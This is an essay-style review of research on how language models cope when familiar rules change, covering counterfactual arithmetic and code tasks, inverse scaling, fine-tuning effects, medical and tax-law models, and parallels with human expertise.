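GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got 98% of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 39% in base 9. Its weaker predecessor, GPT-3.5, fell from 99% to 10%. Both usually gave the next number in base 9 correctly (90% and 77%), so misreading the instruction explains only part of the fall. The two models scored about the same in base 10, but the weaker one lost more in base 9, the opposite of what happened in bridge. GPT-4 got 88% of the base 9 sums right when Wu and colleagues first showed it 16 worked examples.

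Another of their tests shows that how we measure a loss matters a lot. In the programming language Python, the first item in a list is number 0. The researchers asked models to predict the output of programs in an invented language identical to Python except that lists start at 1.

| Model | Correct under the usual rule | Correct under the altered rule | Points lost | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
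| GPT-4 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 48.7 | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.0% | 10.6% | 43.4 | 80% |
| Claude (an early version) | 36.3% | 6.2% | 30.1 | 83% |

As in bridge, the strongest model lost the most points and still came first. It lost the smallest share of its starting score, however. Claude had only 36 points to lose, so the floor problem applies as well.

One result looks like a reversal, in which the model that did better under the usual rule did worse under the changed one. The models read a description that used compass directions to place three objects, and had to give the objects' coordinates. The researchers then turned the compass upside down, so that north pointed where south usually does. GPT-4's score fell from 98% to 9%, while that of Google's PaLM-2 rose from 84% to 91%. Both models gave the new directions correctly every time they were asked directly, so GPT-4's trouble was in applying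 the new rule, as Anderson's theory would predict for an expert with a strong old habit.

However, these scores come from a version of the test in which the models were told to think step by step. Without that instruction, PaLM-2 was already ahead under the usual rule (90% to 79%), so GPT-4 could hardly count as the expert. The two models also came from different companies and had trained on different text. Wu and colleagues point out that some software for drawing graphs has an upside-down vertical axis, and PaLM-2's training text may have contained more examples of this. When they turned the compass by a quarter turn instead of a half turn, PaLM-2 scored only 38%. On most of the eleven tasks, the models that did better under the usual rules also did better under the altered ones.

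### When larger models did worse

Comparing models of different sizes from the same family removes much of this uncertainty, because they have usually been trained on similar text in a similar way. Researchers call it inverse scaling when performance gets worse as models get larger. The clearest cases resemble the bridge experiment, and some go further.

In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023), Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues swapped the names of Python's built-in commands. Normally, `len` counts the items in something, and `print` displays something on the screen. To display the length of the word "bridge", a programmer would write `print(len("bridge"))`. Python works from the inside out, so it counts the letters and then displays 6.

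Python also lets a programmer reassign these names. After the line `len, print = print, len`, the name `len` displays a value and the name `print` returns its length. The correct code is now `len(print("bridge"))`, which looks wrong but displays 6. The usual code, `print(len("bridge"))`, would display the word "bridge" and then crash, because `len` now returns nothing for `print` to measure.

The swap is hard to class as surface or deep. It resembles a surface change because only the names have changed, and the plan of counting first and displaying second still works. But the old names are still available and now do something else, so code that used to work fails. When a card company replaces hearts with stars, by comparison, nobody can play a heart by mistake. A programmer who thinks in terms of the plan only has to exchange two words. For a system that has mainly learned which words tend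 to follow others, the swap is closer to a deep change. Kershaw's fast typists, who often hit the old keys, were in a similar position.

The researchers took 1,000 functions (short, self-contained pieces of code) from public projects and put a swap at the top of each. They then compared the probability that each model gave to the original code, which was now wrong, with the probability it gave to the corrected code. Every model gave the wrong code a higher probability every time. In two families, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT, the larger models favoured the wrong code more strongly. Among the four original GPT-3 models, which ranged from 0.35 billion to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), performance got worse with each increase in size.

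This is a lost advantage when measured by accuracy, since large and small models alike scored zero, but a reversal when measured by how strongly they favoured the wrong code. The second measure is more informative here because a score of zero can't fall. It matters less in practice, because a model that always writes the wrong code does no more damage when it gives that code a probability of 99% instead of 90%, although the model may be harder to correct.

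The trend also didn't hold for every model. Salesforce models trained on a lot of code showed little change with size, and extra training on Python alone made them worse. OpenAI's two Codex models, also trained on code, seemed to improve with size, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

These models were trained to predict text, so they should favour the usual code, which is far more common. Nobody had asked them to write code that worked. Miceli-Barone and colleagues partly addressed this limitation by showing chat models both versions of each program and asking which was more likely to be correct. Guessing would have scored 50%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose correctly less than 4% of the time, and two versions of Claude between 10% and 18%.

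In a separate conversation, ChatGPT correctly explained that the first line had swapped the two commands. When asked whether the code it had just written was right, it said yes, although the code used the old names. GPT-4 showed the same gap between stating a rule and applying it with the upside-down compass.

The researchers also swapped less common functions from particular projects or libraries. The original GPT-3 models still favoured the wrong code, and the larger models favoured it more, but the preference was weaker than with common functions. This fits Anderson's claim that rules grow stronger with use.

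### Redefining pi

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse. One winning task, Redefine, gives a familiar symbol or word a new meaning. A typical question redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The model must choose between 4, which follows the new definition, and 3, which follows the old one. Human checkers agreed with the intended answers on every question they sampled.

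This change is very small but deep, because recalling the usual value of π now gives the wrong answer. In every family of models, the largest did worse than the smallest. All the smallest models beat guessing, while more than half of the largest only matched it or did worse. The organisers didn't test the models on the same questions with the usual definitions, but larger models are generally better at recalling such facts. If that was true here, the change reversed the models' ranking, which never happened in the bridge experiment.

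McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the information in the question. A very small model may barely have learned that π begins with 3, so little prevents it from using the value given in the question, 462.

The small models may have chosen 4 only because they had just read a number beginning with 4, not because they understood the redefinition. If so, they might also choose 4 if the question said that π is *not* 462. Another of the 11 winning tasks showed that many models ignore the word "not" in a question.

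A simple control would show whether knowledge of π causes the harm. Researchers could define an invented word, such as "zorp", as 462 and ask for its first digit. If large models answered correctly for zorp but not for π, the old meaning of π would be the cause, which would make this negative transfer in the strict sense. The invented word would serve the same purpose as the people in Luchins's experiment who skipped the practice puzzles. If large models failed on both, they would have a more general problem with new definitions.

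In other winning tasks, the instruction conflicted with a familiar phrase. In one, models had to complete a quote beginning "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ended in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to finish it with "fonder", and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. In another, models had to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake, and larger models more often corrected the mistake. Extra training to follow instructions made this worse in two model families. Neither task changed a rule of English, so both are closer to Wiley's baseball puzzles than to a modified card game.

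The contest shows that such cases exist but gives little evidence of how common they are. Its 99 entries came from people who were looking for inverse scaling and had to show a trend on the GPT-3 models when they entered. But the organisers guarded against flukes by testing the entries on private models that the entrants couldn't try in advance. For most of the winning tasks, the trend appeared in the majority of model families.

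### Trends that turned upward

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, gave the 11 winning tasks to Google's PaLM models. The largest was trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. On six tasks, performance fell as models grew, then rose in the largest ones. It rose steadily on one task, and the other four still showed inverse scaling.

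They speculate that each task contains an easier task that can distract a model from the real one. On the question about absence, the easier task is to complete the proverb. A small model can do neither task and more or less guesses. A medium-sized model can complete the proverb, so it reliably gives the wrong answer. A large enough model can do both tasks and follows the instruction.

The pattern was similar in the 2008 chess experiments with people, where the familiar checkmate hurt mid-level players most. In both cases, whether skill seems to bring rigidity or flexibility depends on which skill levels researchers compare.

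However, Wei and colleagues warn that even after the recovery, the largest model did only about as well as the smallest one, or worse, on many of these tasks. Redefine, the task most like a changed rule, was one of the four that didn't turn upward. The percentages below are for PaLM, and guessing would score 50%.

| Size of model (billions of parameters) | Question alone | After one worked example | After the same example with its reasoning |
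|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 8 | 64.7% | 65.2% | 62.5% |
| 62 | 56.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| 540 | 44.1% | 65.3% | 71.4% |

A single worked example removed most of the decline. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning and the models reasoned before answering, the larger models did better than the smaller ones. Part of that gap came from the smallest model getting worse, probably because it was too weak to reason in steps. The largest model's best score, 71.4%, was no better than the smallest model's score without help.

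The example seems to have shown the larger models that the new definition was meant to be used. This suggests they could apply a redefinition better than their first scores implied, but tended not to without an example. The bridge experts presumably didn't need telling that the new rule was in force. A low score on a test of this kind can therefore reflect how a model interprets an odd request as well as how flexible it is, and researchers have to separate the two before they compare models with people.

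### Old answers from reasoning models

Developers later trained models to reason at length before answering, without needing an example. Two studies from 2025 found that this did not fully solve the problem. In *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning*, Kim and colleagues wrote medical questions designed to exploit mental set, so that a familiar pattern pointed to the wrong answer. The leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o1, did worse than physicians. No rule of medicine had changed, so the study did not test a deep change, but it does show that human experts coped better than the models with cases that didn't fit the usual pattern.

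Jang and colleagues, in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered well-known puzzles and mathematics problems so that the usual solution no longer worked, which is a deep change. Reasoning models often overrode a clearly stated condition and solved the familiar version. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to detect a changed condition, but also to dismiss it as a mistake. Something similar may have happened to the senior tax practitioners, who did worse after studying a case more closely.

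Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, tested much newer models on probability. They ran each model with and without extended reasoning, using models from eight companies, including ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. The models averaged 96% on 50 textbook exercises and 59% on 20 exercises where intuition tends to mislead people. The best model on the second set, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, scored 84%.

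Some of the 20 were famous paradoxes that the researchers had disguised with a surface change, telling a different story with the same mathematics. The models were almost perfect on nearly all the original versions, but their scores fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised ones. Most of the worst results came from models running without extended reasoning.

That is a surprisingly large effect for a surface change, which barely hurt Frensch and Sternberg's bridge experts. It suggests that the models were relying partly on the wording of the famous versions, as the physics students relied on blocks and slopes. The stronger models sometimes named the original puzzle in their answers, so a perfect disguise might have hurt them more. But a new story can also make a problem harder to follow, and the study had no comparison group of people who knew the original puzzles.

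One of the altered puzzles made a deep change to the well-known Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors. One hides a car and the other two hide animals. The host, who knows where everything is, opens another door to reveal an animal and offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining door. The contestant should switch, because the first choice hides the car only a third of the time and the remaining door hides it the rest of the time.

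In the altered version, the contestant wants one of the two sheep instead of the car, because its billionaire owner would pay a fortune to have it back. The contestant can recognise this golden sheep, but the host can't tell the two sheep apart. After the contestant chooses a door, the host opens a different door that hides a sheep, picking at random if there are two, and the contestant sees the ordinary sheep.

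We can find the answer by imagining six games in which the contestant picks each prize twice:

- In two games, the contestant picked the golden sheep. The host can only reveal the ordinary one.
- In two games, the contestant picked the ordinary sheep. The host has to reveal the golden one, so these games don't match what happened.
- In two games, the contestant picked the car. The host reveals the ordinary sheep in one of them, on average.

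Three games match what the contestant saw, and in two of them the golden sheep is behind the door they first chose. The contestant should therefore stay, whereas the famous answer is to switch.

Several models gave the old answer, which was to switch. That makes the mistake better evidence of interference than an ordinary one would be. Someone who had never heard of the puzzle would probably say that switching makes no difference, since two doors are left. But Avena and colleagues don't say how many models made the mistake or whether they were the stronger or the weaker ones, so we can't class the result as a larger loss, a lost advantage or a reversal. The result also comes from only one puzzle, although they put it to each model four times.

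### Games in disguise

Disguising a game does much less harm than disguising a paradox, at least for the models that Rada and Lisý (2026) tested in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*. They used tic-tac-toe, in which a program can work out exactly which moves are best. In one disguise, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This sounds like a new game, but we can arrange the numbers in a grid:

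| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do. Claiming a number is therefore the same as marking a square, and every good move in tic-tac-toe has an exact equivalent. Only the surface of the game changes, though far more thoroughly than when a pack of cards gets new pictures. The researchers then made the game harder to recognise by adding 5 to every number, which raised the winning total to 30. They also presented it as a story about crossing a river in three jumps.

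The table gives the share of moves that were among the best available, for six small and medium-sized models playing against a perfect opponent.

| Model | Ordinary tic-tac-toe | Number game with a total of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 97.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.5% |

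Of the six models, only the two weakest at the ordinary game got worse. The small improvements may be due to chance, but the models also wrote more before each move when the disguise was harder, which could have helped. The pattern resembles one reading of the bridge experiment, in which a new appearance hurt novices more than experts. But it didn't hold for every disguise. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 did worse on the river story, and Rada and Lisý found no disguise that made every model play worse.

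Recognising the game as tic-tac-toe doesn't seem to have been essential. Only about a quarter of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's reasoning summaries for the number game with a total of 30 mentioned tic-tac-toe, yet nearly all its moves were among the best. The model may have recognised the game without mentioning it, but Rada and Lisý think it more likely that it worked out its moves from the rules it was given.

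This comparison excluded the strongest models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because they already played ordinary tic-tac-toe almost perfectly. But they aren't experts at games in general. In Connect Four, where players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, three of the strongest models each played ten games against a search program and lost them all. A test of how experts respond to a new rule would have to start with a game they play well.

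Tic-tac-toe would suit such a test. If the first player to complete a line lost, the board would look the same but the usual strategy would lose games. A program could still calculate the best moves, so researchers could measure the effects of a surface change and a deep change to the same game on the same scale. They could also count how often a model made a move that was right only under the old rule.

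Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) built text adventures in which a model has to work out a hidden rule from examples, such as which weapon defeats which guardian, and then act on it. Replacing meaningful names with invented ones had very little effect. The models did worse than people mainly because they had trouble finding the rule and carrying out the steps. The tests had no familiar rule to interfere, so they measure learning a new rule more than giving up an old one.

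### Old rules on unfamiliar boards

A model can also break rules that nobody has changed. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for the best move in 1,500 chess positions. A third were well-known openings, a third came from ten random moves by each side, and a third had pieces placed at random. Chase and Simon had scrambled chess boards for the same reason, but they tested memory rather than play.

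With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made no illegal moves in the positions that followed random moves, but it made illegal moves in more than 10% of the scattered ones. With minimal reasoning, it made mostly illegal moves in the scattered positions. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, tested at their lowest reasoning settings, made illegal moves in 52% and 72% of the scattered positions, compared with 0.2% and 2.2% in the openings. Claude's 72% is somewhat inflated because 40% of its answers in the scattered positions ran past the length limit. Excluding those answers, the rate was 54%.

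Pleiss and colleagues argue that unfamiliar positions should make a player slower but no more likely to break the rules, since the rules are the same in every position. They cite an experiment in which people looked for checks on chessboards that used letters instead of the usual symbols. Experts and novices both took longer but made mistakes less than 1% of the time.

Most of GPT-5's errors seem to come from a specific weakness in spotting or answering a check, which the scattered boards exposed far more often than the openings did. The player to move was in check, and had to deal with the threat to the king at once, in 54% of the scattered positions but only 0.4% of the opening positions. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 22% of the scattered positions where it was in check and in 0.9% of the others. Weaker models such as GPT-4o also made more illegal moves on scattered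 boards when they were not in check, so for them unfamiliarity itself may have mattered.

This complicates the tests that do change a rule, though it is itself neither a surface change nor a deep one. A new rule usually leads to unfamiliar situations as well. In one test, Wu and colleagues swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops and asked whether a series of opening moves was legal. A model that failed might have been following the old arrangement, or it might have been worse at judging boards it had rarely seen. To tell which, researchers would have to check whether the moves it wrongly accepted would have been legal under the old arrangement.

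### How far the gap has closed

The most dramatic scores are several years old. The 39% on base-9 sums and the 4% on swapped Python names come from March 2023 versions of GPT-4, and the decline on redefined symbols comes from even older models. None of the 2026 studies described here repeats those tests, so we can't compare old and new scores to see how much of the gap remains.

The gap is probably much smaller in today's leading models, which can reason at length without being shown how. Worked examples more than doubled GPT-4's score in base 9, and written reasoning removed PaLM's decline on redefined symbols. In chess, when Pleiss and colleagues counted the moves that GPT-5 gave as starting and ending squares, more reasoning cut the share of illegal moves on scattered boards from 65% to 12%. When only appearance changes, the gap has almost disappeared in a game as simple as tic-tac-toe,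 though it was still substantial in the probability puzzles.

There is much less evidence on deep changes. On the altered Monty Hall problem, some models of the GPT-5.4 generation still gave the answer to the original problem when the opposite was correct. We can't tell from this test how often such errors happen, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

The 2026 results also don't show the bridge experiment's pattern, in which experts lost more than novices. The models that lost the most from a disguise were mostly small or running without extended reasoning, so the weaker systems usually lost more. But those were surface changes, which we would expect to hurt experts less. Researchers would have to run something like the redefinition task on several sizes of a current model family, with both a little reasoning and a lot, to find out whether the strongest current models lose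 more than weaker ones under a new rule.

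## Whether specialising an AI system makes its failures sharper

Developers train or tune a specialised AI system mainly for one domain, such as tax or medicine. Such a system may work very well until a rule changes and then hit a competence cliff, a large, sudden fall in performance after a small change in the task. Comparing large models with small ones can't show the effect of specialisation, because a larger model usually knows more about everything.

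The research on human experts suggests an argument for expecting this:

1. Practice under fixed rules ties a skill to those rules.
2. Specialised AI systems get a great deal of practice under fixed rules.
3. Specialised systems should therefore lose more than general ones when the rules change.

The human evidence only partly supports the first step, since much of the bridge experts' skill carried over to the changed game. The second step is true of only some systems, because a developer may tune a model on thousands of examples that all state the same rule in the same words, or may mix those examples with text on other subjects.

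Even if both steps hold, a specialised system could lose more than a general one and still be the better choice afterwards.

AI researchers can test the argument directly by training a copy of a model further under one rule, then comparing the copy with the original under a different rule.

### Tuning a model on one rule

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind with a card game, reported in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. The player has to combine the values of four cards, using each once, to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the instructions gave these values.

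This is a deep change. With a king, a 6, a 5 and a 3, the old solution is 10 + 6 + 5 + 3 = 24. Under the new rule, the king counts as 13, so that sum is 27 and the player needs another solution, such as (13 − 5) × (6 − 3).

The researchers started from a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 that already had some tuning and trained it further in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it tries its own answers and a program rewards the good ones. They did the same with a task of navigating city streets, where the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. This change is closer to a surface one, since the route stays the same.

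| Test under the unfamiliar rule | Before the extra training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, cards described in words | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, cards shown in a picture | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Street directions, scenes described in words | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Street directions, scenes shown in photographs | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

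In all four tests of supervised fine-tuning, the model with more practice did worse than the same model with less, a reversal that counts as negative transfer in the strict sense. But reinforcement learning on the same single rule made the model better at the other rule, so whether practice under a fixed rule ties a skill to that rule depends partly on the kind of practice.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, investigated why supervised fine-tuning did so much damage. They used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. They fine-tuned two models, Qwen and Llama, on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then told the models to use other symbols, such as 1 for up and 2 for down. Success fell from 98% and 92% to zero, a much sharper drop than any bridge player would suffer if the suits were renamed.

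The researchers then gave the models the new instructions but marked their answers by the old ones. The scores returned to 93% and 90%. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they were ignoring the new instructions. In the card game, Llama scored 71% with the usual values and zero when face cards were worth 5 or 7. When the researchers marked those same answers by the old values, it scored 68%.

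Lin and colleagues argue that the models learned to ignore the instructions because the instructions never varied during tuning. Early in the tuning, the models mostly followed new instructions, but they lost this ability as the tuning went on. The students in Crooks and McNeil's water jar experiment also needed a lot of practice before they began to miss the solution they needed. The explanation doesn't cover every case, because Qwen still solved about a quarter of the card problems under the new values, and its answers almost never fitted the old ones.

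Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee flexibility either. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it to train two models on 2,000 similar problems, then tested them on problems increasingly different from those. On the most similar problems, the larger model scored 7.25 percentage points above its untuned version. On the least similar, it scored 2.5 points below its untuned version, and the smaller model scored 3.75 points below its own. There were only 80 problems at each level of similarity, so those drops amount to two and three problems. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) trained small models to work out what characters in a story believe. Their scores rose on the kinds of task used in training but stagnated or fell on others.

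Neither result involves a changed rule. Chen and colleagues also tested their tuned models on mathematics problems with an altered rule, such as a new order of operations, and the larger model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2%. But they didn't give the altered problems to the untuned model, whose score might have fallen just as far.

### Medical models and general ones

Models tuned for a single card game are an extreme case. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models built for medicine in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*. Some questions described one patient and asked which drug-safety rule applied. Others came in pairs, in which one fact about the patient decided whether a rule applied. For example, older adults need a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol if their kidney function is below 30 on a standard measure, but not if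 it is 52.

This test checks whether a model applies a familiar rule automatically, but it isn't a deep change because no rule changes. The 12 medical models scored 17 points lower on the paired questions than on the ordinary ones, and nine general models scored 18 points lower. The general models differed from the medical ones in size and design, so a fairer comparison is between Google's MedGemma and Gemma 3, which are the same size and from the same family.

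| Model | Ordinary questions | Paired questions | Points lost | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 67.6% | 51.4% | 16.2 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 27B (general) | 44.7% | 33.3% | 11.4 | 26% |

This is the same pattern as the bridge result. The specialist lost more points but still scored much higher, and it lost slightly less as a share of its starting score.

Both models were much less accurate when they had to drop a warning than when they had to give one. When the patient's details made a rule apply, MedGemma was right 76% of the time and Gemma 54%. When the details meant that no rule applied, MedGemma was right 32% of the time and Gemma 10%. Medical training seems to have raised both scores by about 22 points and left the gap between them unchanged. If specialisation had made the model more likely to repeat its usual warnings when they didn't apply, the gap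 should have grown.

### Longer training and later learning

More training may help a system that fails under a new rule, unless its earlier training has made it harder to teach. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found signs of this in OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. They compared versions trained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The version trained on more tokens was better at first, but after both were tuned in the same way to follow instructions, it was 2 to 3% worse on several tests.

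To find out why, the researchers made random changes of equal size to the parameters of much smaller models. The longer a model had trained, the more damage the changes did. Gentler tuning does less damage but also teaches the model less. Models with seven billion parameters showed no such effect when trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

These models changed easily and lost abilities they already had, so this is not entrenchment, in which an expert's schemas resist change. The extra training also used broad text, so we can learn little from the result about narrow practice.

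Loss of plasticity is closer to what Dane had in mind. A network that loses plasticity becomes worse at learning new material, whether or not it still remembers the old. In 2024 Dohare and colleagues showed that this tends to happen after long training on changing data, and sooner in smaller networks. Their experiments used image-recognition tasks far simpler than language.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens of each, and then started again with the first. After every cycle, they copied the model and measured how quickly the copy learned Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight. Training on the other languages helped most of the models at first,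 but eventually every model began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. The smallest models got worse after the first cycle, while one with 83 million parameters didn't until after the seventh.

The researchers fitted a formula to the starting point of the decline:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

Here P is the number of parameters, excluding those that only represent individual tokens, and T is the number of five-billion-token blocks of training before the decline begins. The formula gives about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with a billion parameters, and about 9 trillion tokens for one with seven billion. A model seven times as large can train on only about five times as many tokens before it declines. Both estimates are for models far larger than any tested, but they are consistent with what Springer and colleagues saw.

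These results don't support the argument about specialisation. The models lost plasticity while learning eight languages, which isn't narrow practice. Three of them also lost it when the languages were mixed together, and one of those declined later than it had when the languages came one after another. The changing environment therefore gave the networks no protection, although Dane suggested that it keeps human experts flexible. The effect was small enough that differences between the languages often hid it. The study also measured how fast a model learns from billions of tokens, whereas someone who states a new rule in a prompt wants the model to follow it at once.

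### Applying a tax law that has changed

Tax law is a more practical test, because it changes often and many people already use AI for legal research. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 115 questions about German laws, including tax statutes, that the legislature amended after the models' training ended. In one question, a tenant emails an objection to an eviction. Until the end of 2024 the objection needed a handwritten signature, but since then an email has been enough.

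| Model | From memory | With web search | With a search of the law in force on the relevant date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |

The table shows how often each model reached the right conclusion. Many of the questions had only two possible answers, so even 40% is worse than it looks. Working from memory, neither model gave fully correct reasoning for any question. Claude's answers included 22 warnings that it might lack the information, and ChatGPT's included none.

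This has a different cause from the similar-looking stubbornness of the tax practitioners in 1991. Those practitioners had just read the case that should have changed their answer, while the models had never been given the new law. An accountant who had missed the change would make the same mistakes, and we would call that accountant out of date rather than inflexible. Once the models could consult the right version of the law, they usually reached the right conclusion, although their reasoning was fully correct only about half the time.

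Sometimes an older version of the law is the right one to apply. An adviser working in 2026, for example, may have to deal with a tax return from 2023. A system that replaced every old rule with the new one would get such cases wrong. Prior and colleagues also asked questions about past events to which an older version of the law applied. ChatGPT-5.2 answered 50% of the simpler questions correctly from memory, 47% with web search and 73% when it searched only the law in force at the time.

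Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, altered the figures in a set of tax statutes, in the clients' cases, or in both. They put the altered law in the prompt so that the models would not be missing information. These are the results for four of their 12 models on yes-or-no questions that required a calculation.

| Model | Original | New figures in the case | New figures in the law | New figures in both |
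|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 86% | 84% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 82% | 81% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 80% | 81% | 80% |

The stronger models lost most of their advantage under the new law, but they lost just as much when the case had new figures and the law stayed the same. The old law therefore can't be the main cause of the loss, though someone who saw only the columns for the original and the new law would probably think the change in the law was responsible.

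A better explanation is that the stronger models had seen the test before. Kordjamshidi and colleagues checked how well models could pick out the original wording of a question from close paraphrases. By their estimate, contamination was about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and just over 30% for GPT-4.1. A remembered answer stops being useful once any figure changes, whether in the client's details or in the law.

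When both sets of figures were changed, GPT-5 scored below GPT-4.1 on the yes-or-no questions, but guessing would get 50% of those right. When the models had to calculate the exact tax under the same conditions, GPT-5 got 74% right and GPT-4.1 got 32%. Changing only the law lowered GPT-5's score on that task by just three points.

Claude Opus 4 was an exception. It calculated the tax correctly in 49% of the original cases and 51% of those with new figures, but only 30% of those where the law had changed. Applying the old law could produce that pattern. Confirming this would require checking whether the wrong amounts were the ones the old law would have given.

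The researchers also tried having a model turn the facts of each case into formal statements, to which an ordinary computer program then applied the law. With this setup, GPT-5 scored 95% on the yes-or-no questions under both the old law and the new. Habits learned under the old law can't affect the program, but somebody has to write each new rule into it correctly.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

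A model can be specialised and broadly trained at once, whereas an accountant who spends ten years on tax can't spend those years on everything else. *SteuerLLM* (2026) describes a model for German tax law whose developers combined tax material with a large amount of general instruction data to preserve its general reasoning abilities. The second step of the argument is much weaker for such a model than for one tuned on a single card game. A good score on tax exams wouldn't show how well the model handles changed rules, though, since an exam normally tests the law as it stands.

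A model can also be given the new rule in every prompt, whereas a busy accountant may forget it within hours. This helps only if the model still follows its instructions. Lin and colleagues' tuned models did not apply the new rule, even though it was in every prompt.

Retraining a model also takes far less time than retraining a profession. Developers can keep the old version and go back to it if the new one is worse, which nobody can do with a person. But on the day a law takes effect, there may be hardly any worked examples to train on, so a system may have to rely on its prompt for a while.

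AI failures are more worrying than human ones because every copy of a model has learned the same things and may make the same mistake on the same day. When a tax rule changes, accountants' mistakes are spread out because some hear about the change early and others late.

Suppose 1,000 firms each face a 5% risk of misapplying a new tax rule. If their mistakes are independent, about 50 firms should get it wrong, and almost certainly fewer than 100. If they all rely on one model, there may instead be a 95% chance that none get it wrong and a 5% chance that all do. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a tax authority could deal with 50 faulty returns much more easily than with 1,000. Having a second copy of the model check the work wouldn't help much, since it would probably make the same mistake.

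Using models from different companies might not help as much as we would hope. In Hou and colleagues' study, 25 of the 28 models were worse at dropping a drug warning than at giving one. But once somebody notices a shared error, a single correction can reach all 1,000 firms.

### Training on varied rules

If models ignore instructions that never change, developers could vary the instructions during training. Lin and colleagues did this in Sokoban by choosing random words for the four directions in every example and stating what each word meant. The tuned models solved 84 to 92% of puzzles with unfamiliar commands, compared with none before, and still solved 91% of the ordinary ones. When the researchers marked the answers by the old commands, the scores fell to zero, so the models had stopped using the old commands.

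Variety helped less with the deep change. The researchers trained models on several values for the face cards and then tested them on other values.

| Training for the card game | Face cards worth 5 or 7 | Face cards worth more than 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One set of values, answers only | 0–25% | 0–7% |
| Varied values, answers only | 64–72% | 6–10% |
| One set of values, with written reasoning | 90–93% | 83–86% |
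| Varied values, with written reasoning | 93% | 89–90% |

The ranges cover both models. Examples with written reasoning helped more than varied values did, especially with numbers larger than any in training. In Sokoban, where only the names changed, variety helped more than reasoning. Perhaps variety trains a model to take an instruction into account, and reasoning trains it to work out what follows from it, but this is only a guess from two small tasks. The scores are also slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best version of each model by its average on these same tests.

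*Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies a model that chooses an action from a list instead of writing text. To save computation, one version processes each possible action separately from the rule and the facts, which made it bad at applying rules. The researchers then trained this version on pairs of cases that differed in a single fact. In one pair, the policy is to release a payment unless the request is past the deadline. One request is on time and the other is late, so the right action changes from release to deny.

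Getting both cases right is a demanding standard, because a model that always denies payment would get one case right in every pair. The model got both right in 30% of 150 new pairs before the training and in 98.7% (148 pairs) afterwards. A copy given the same amount of training on unrelated material got both right in 29%.

Rajput and colleagues nevertheless do not say that the model follows rules, because in each pair the facts changed while the rule stayed the same. The model may have learned that late requests lead to denial without using the stated policy. Only a test that changes the policy would show whether this is the case.

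| Policy in the prompt | Request | Right action | Action of a model that has learned "late means deny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny late requests, release the rest | On time | Release | Release |
| Deny late requests, release the rest | Late | Deny | Deny |
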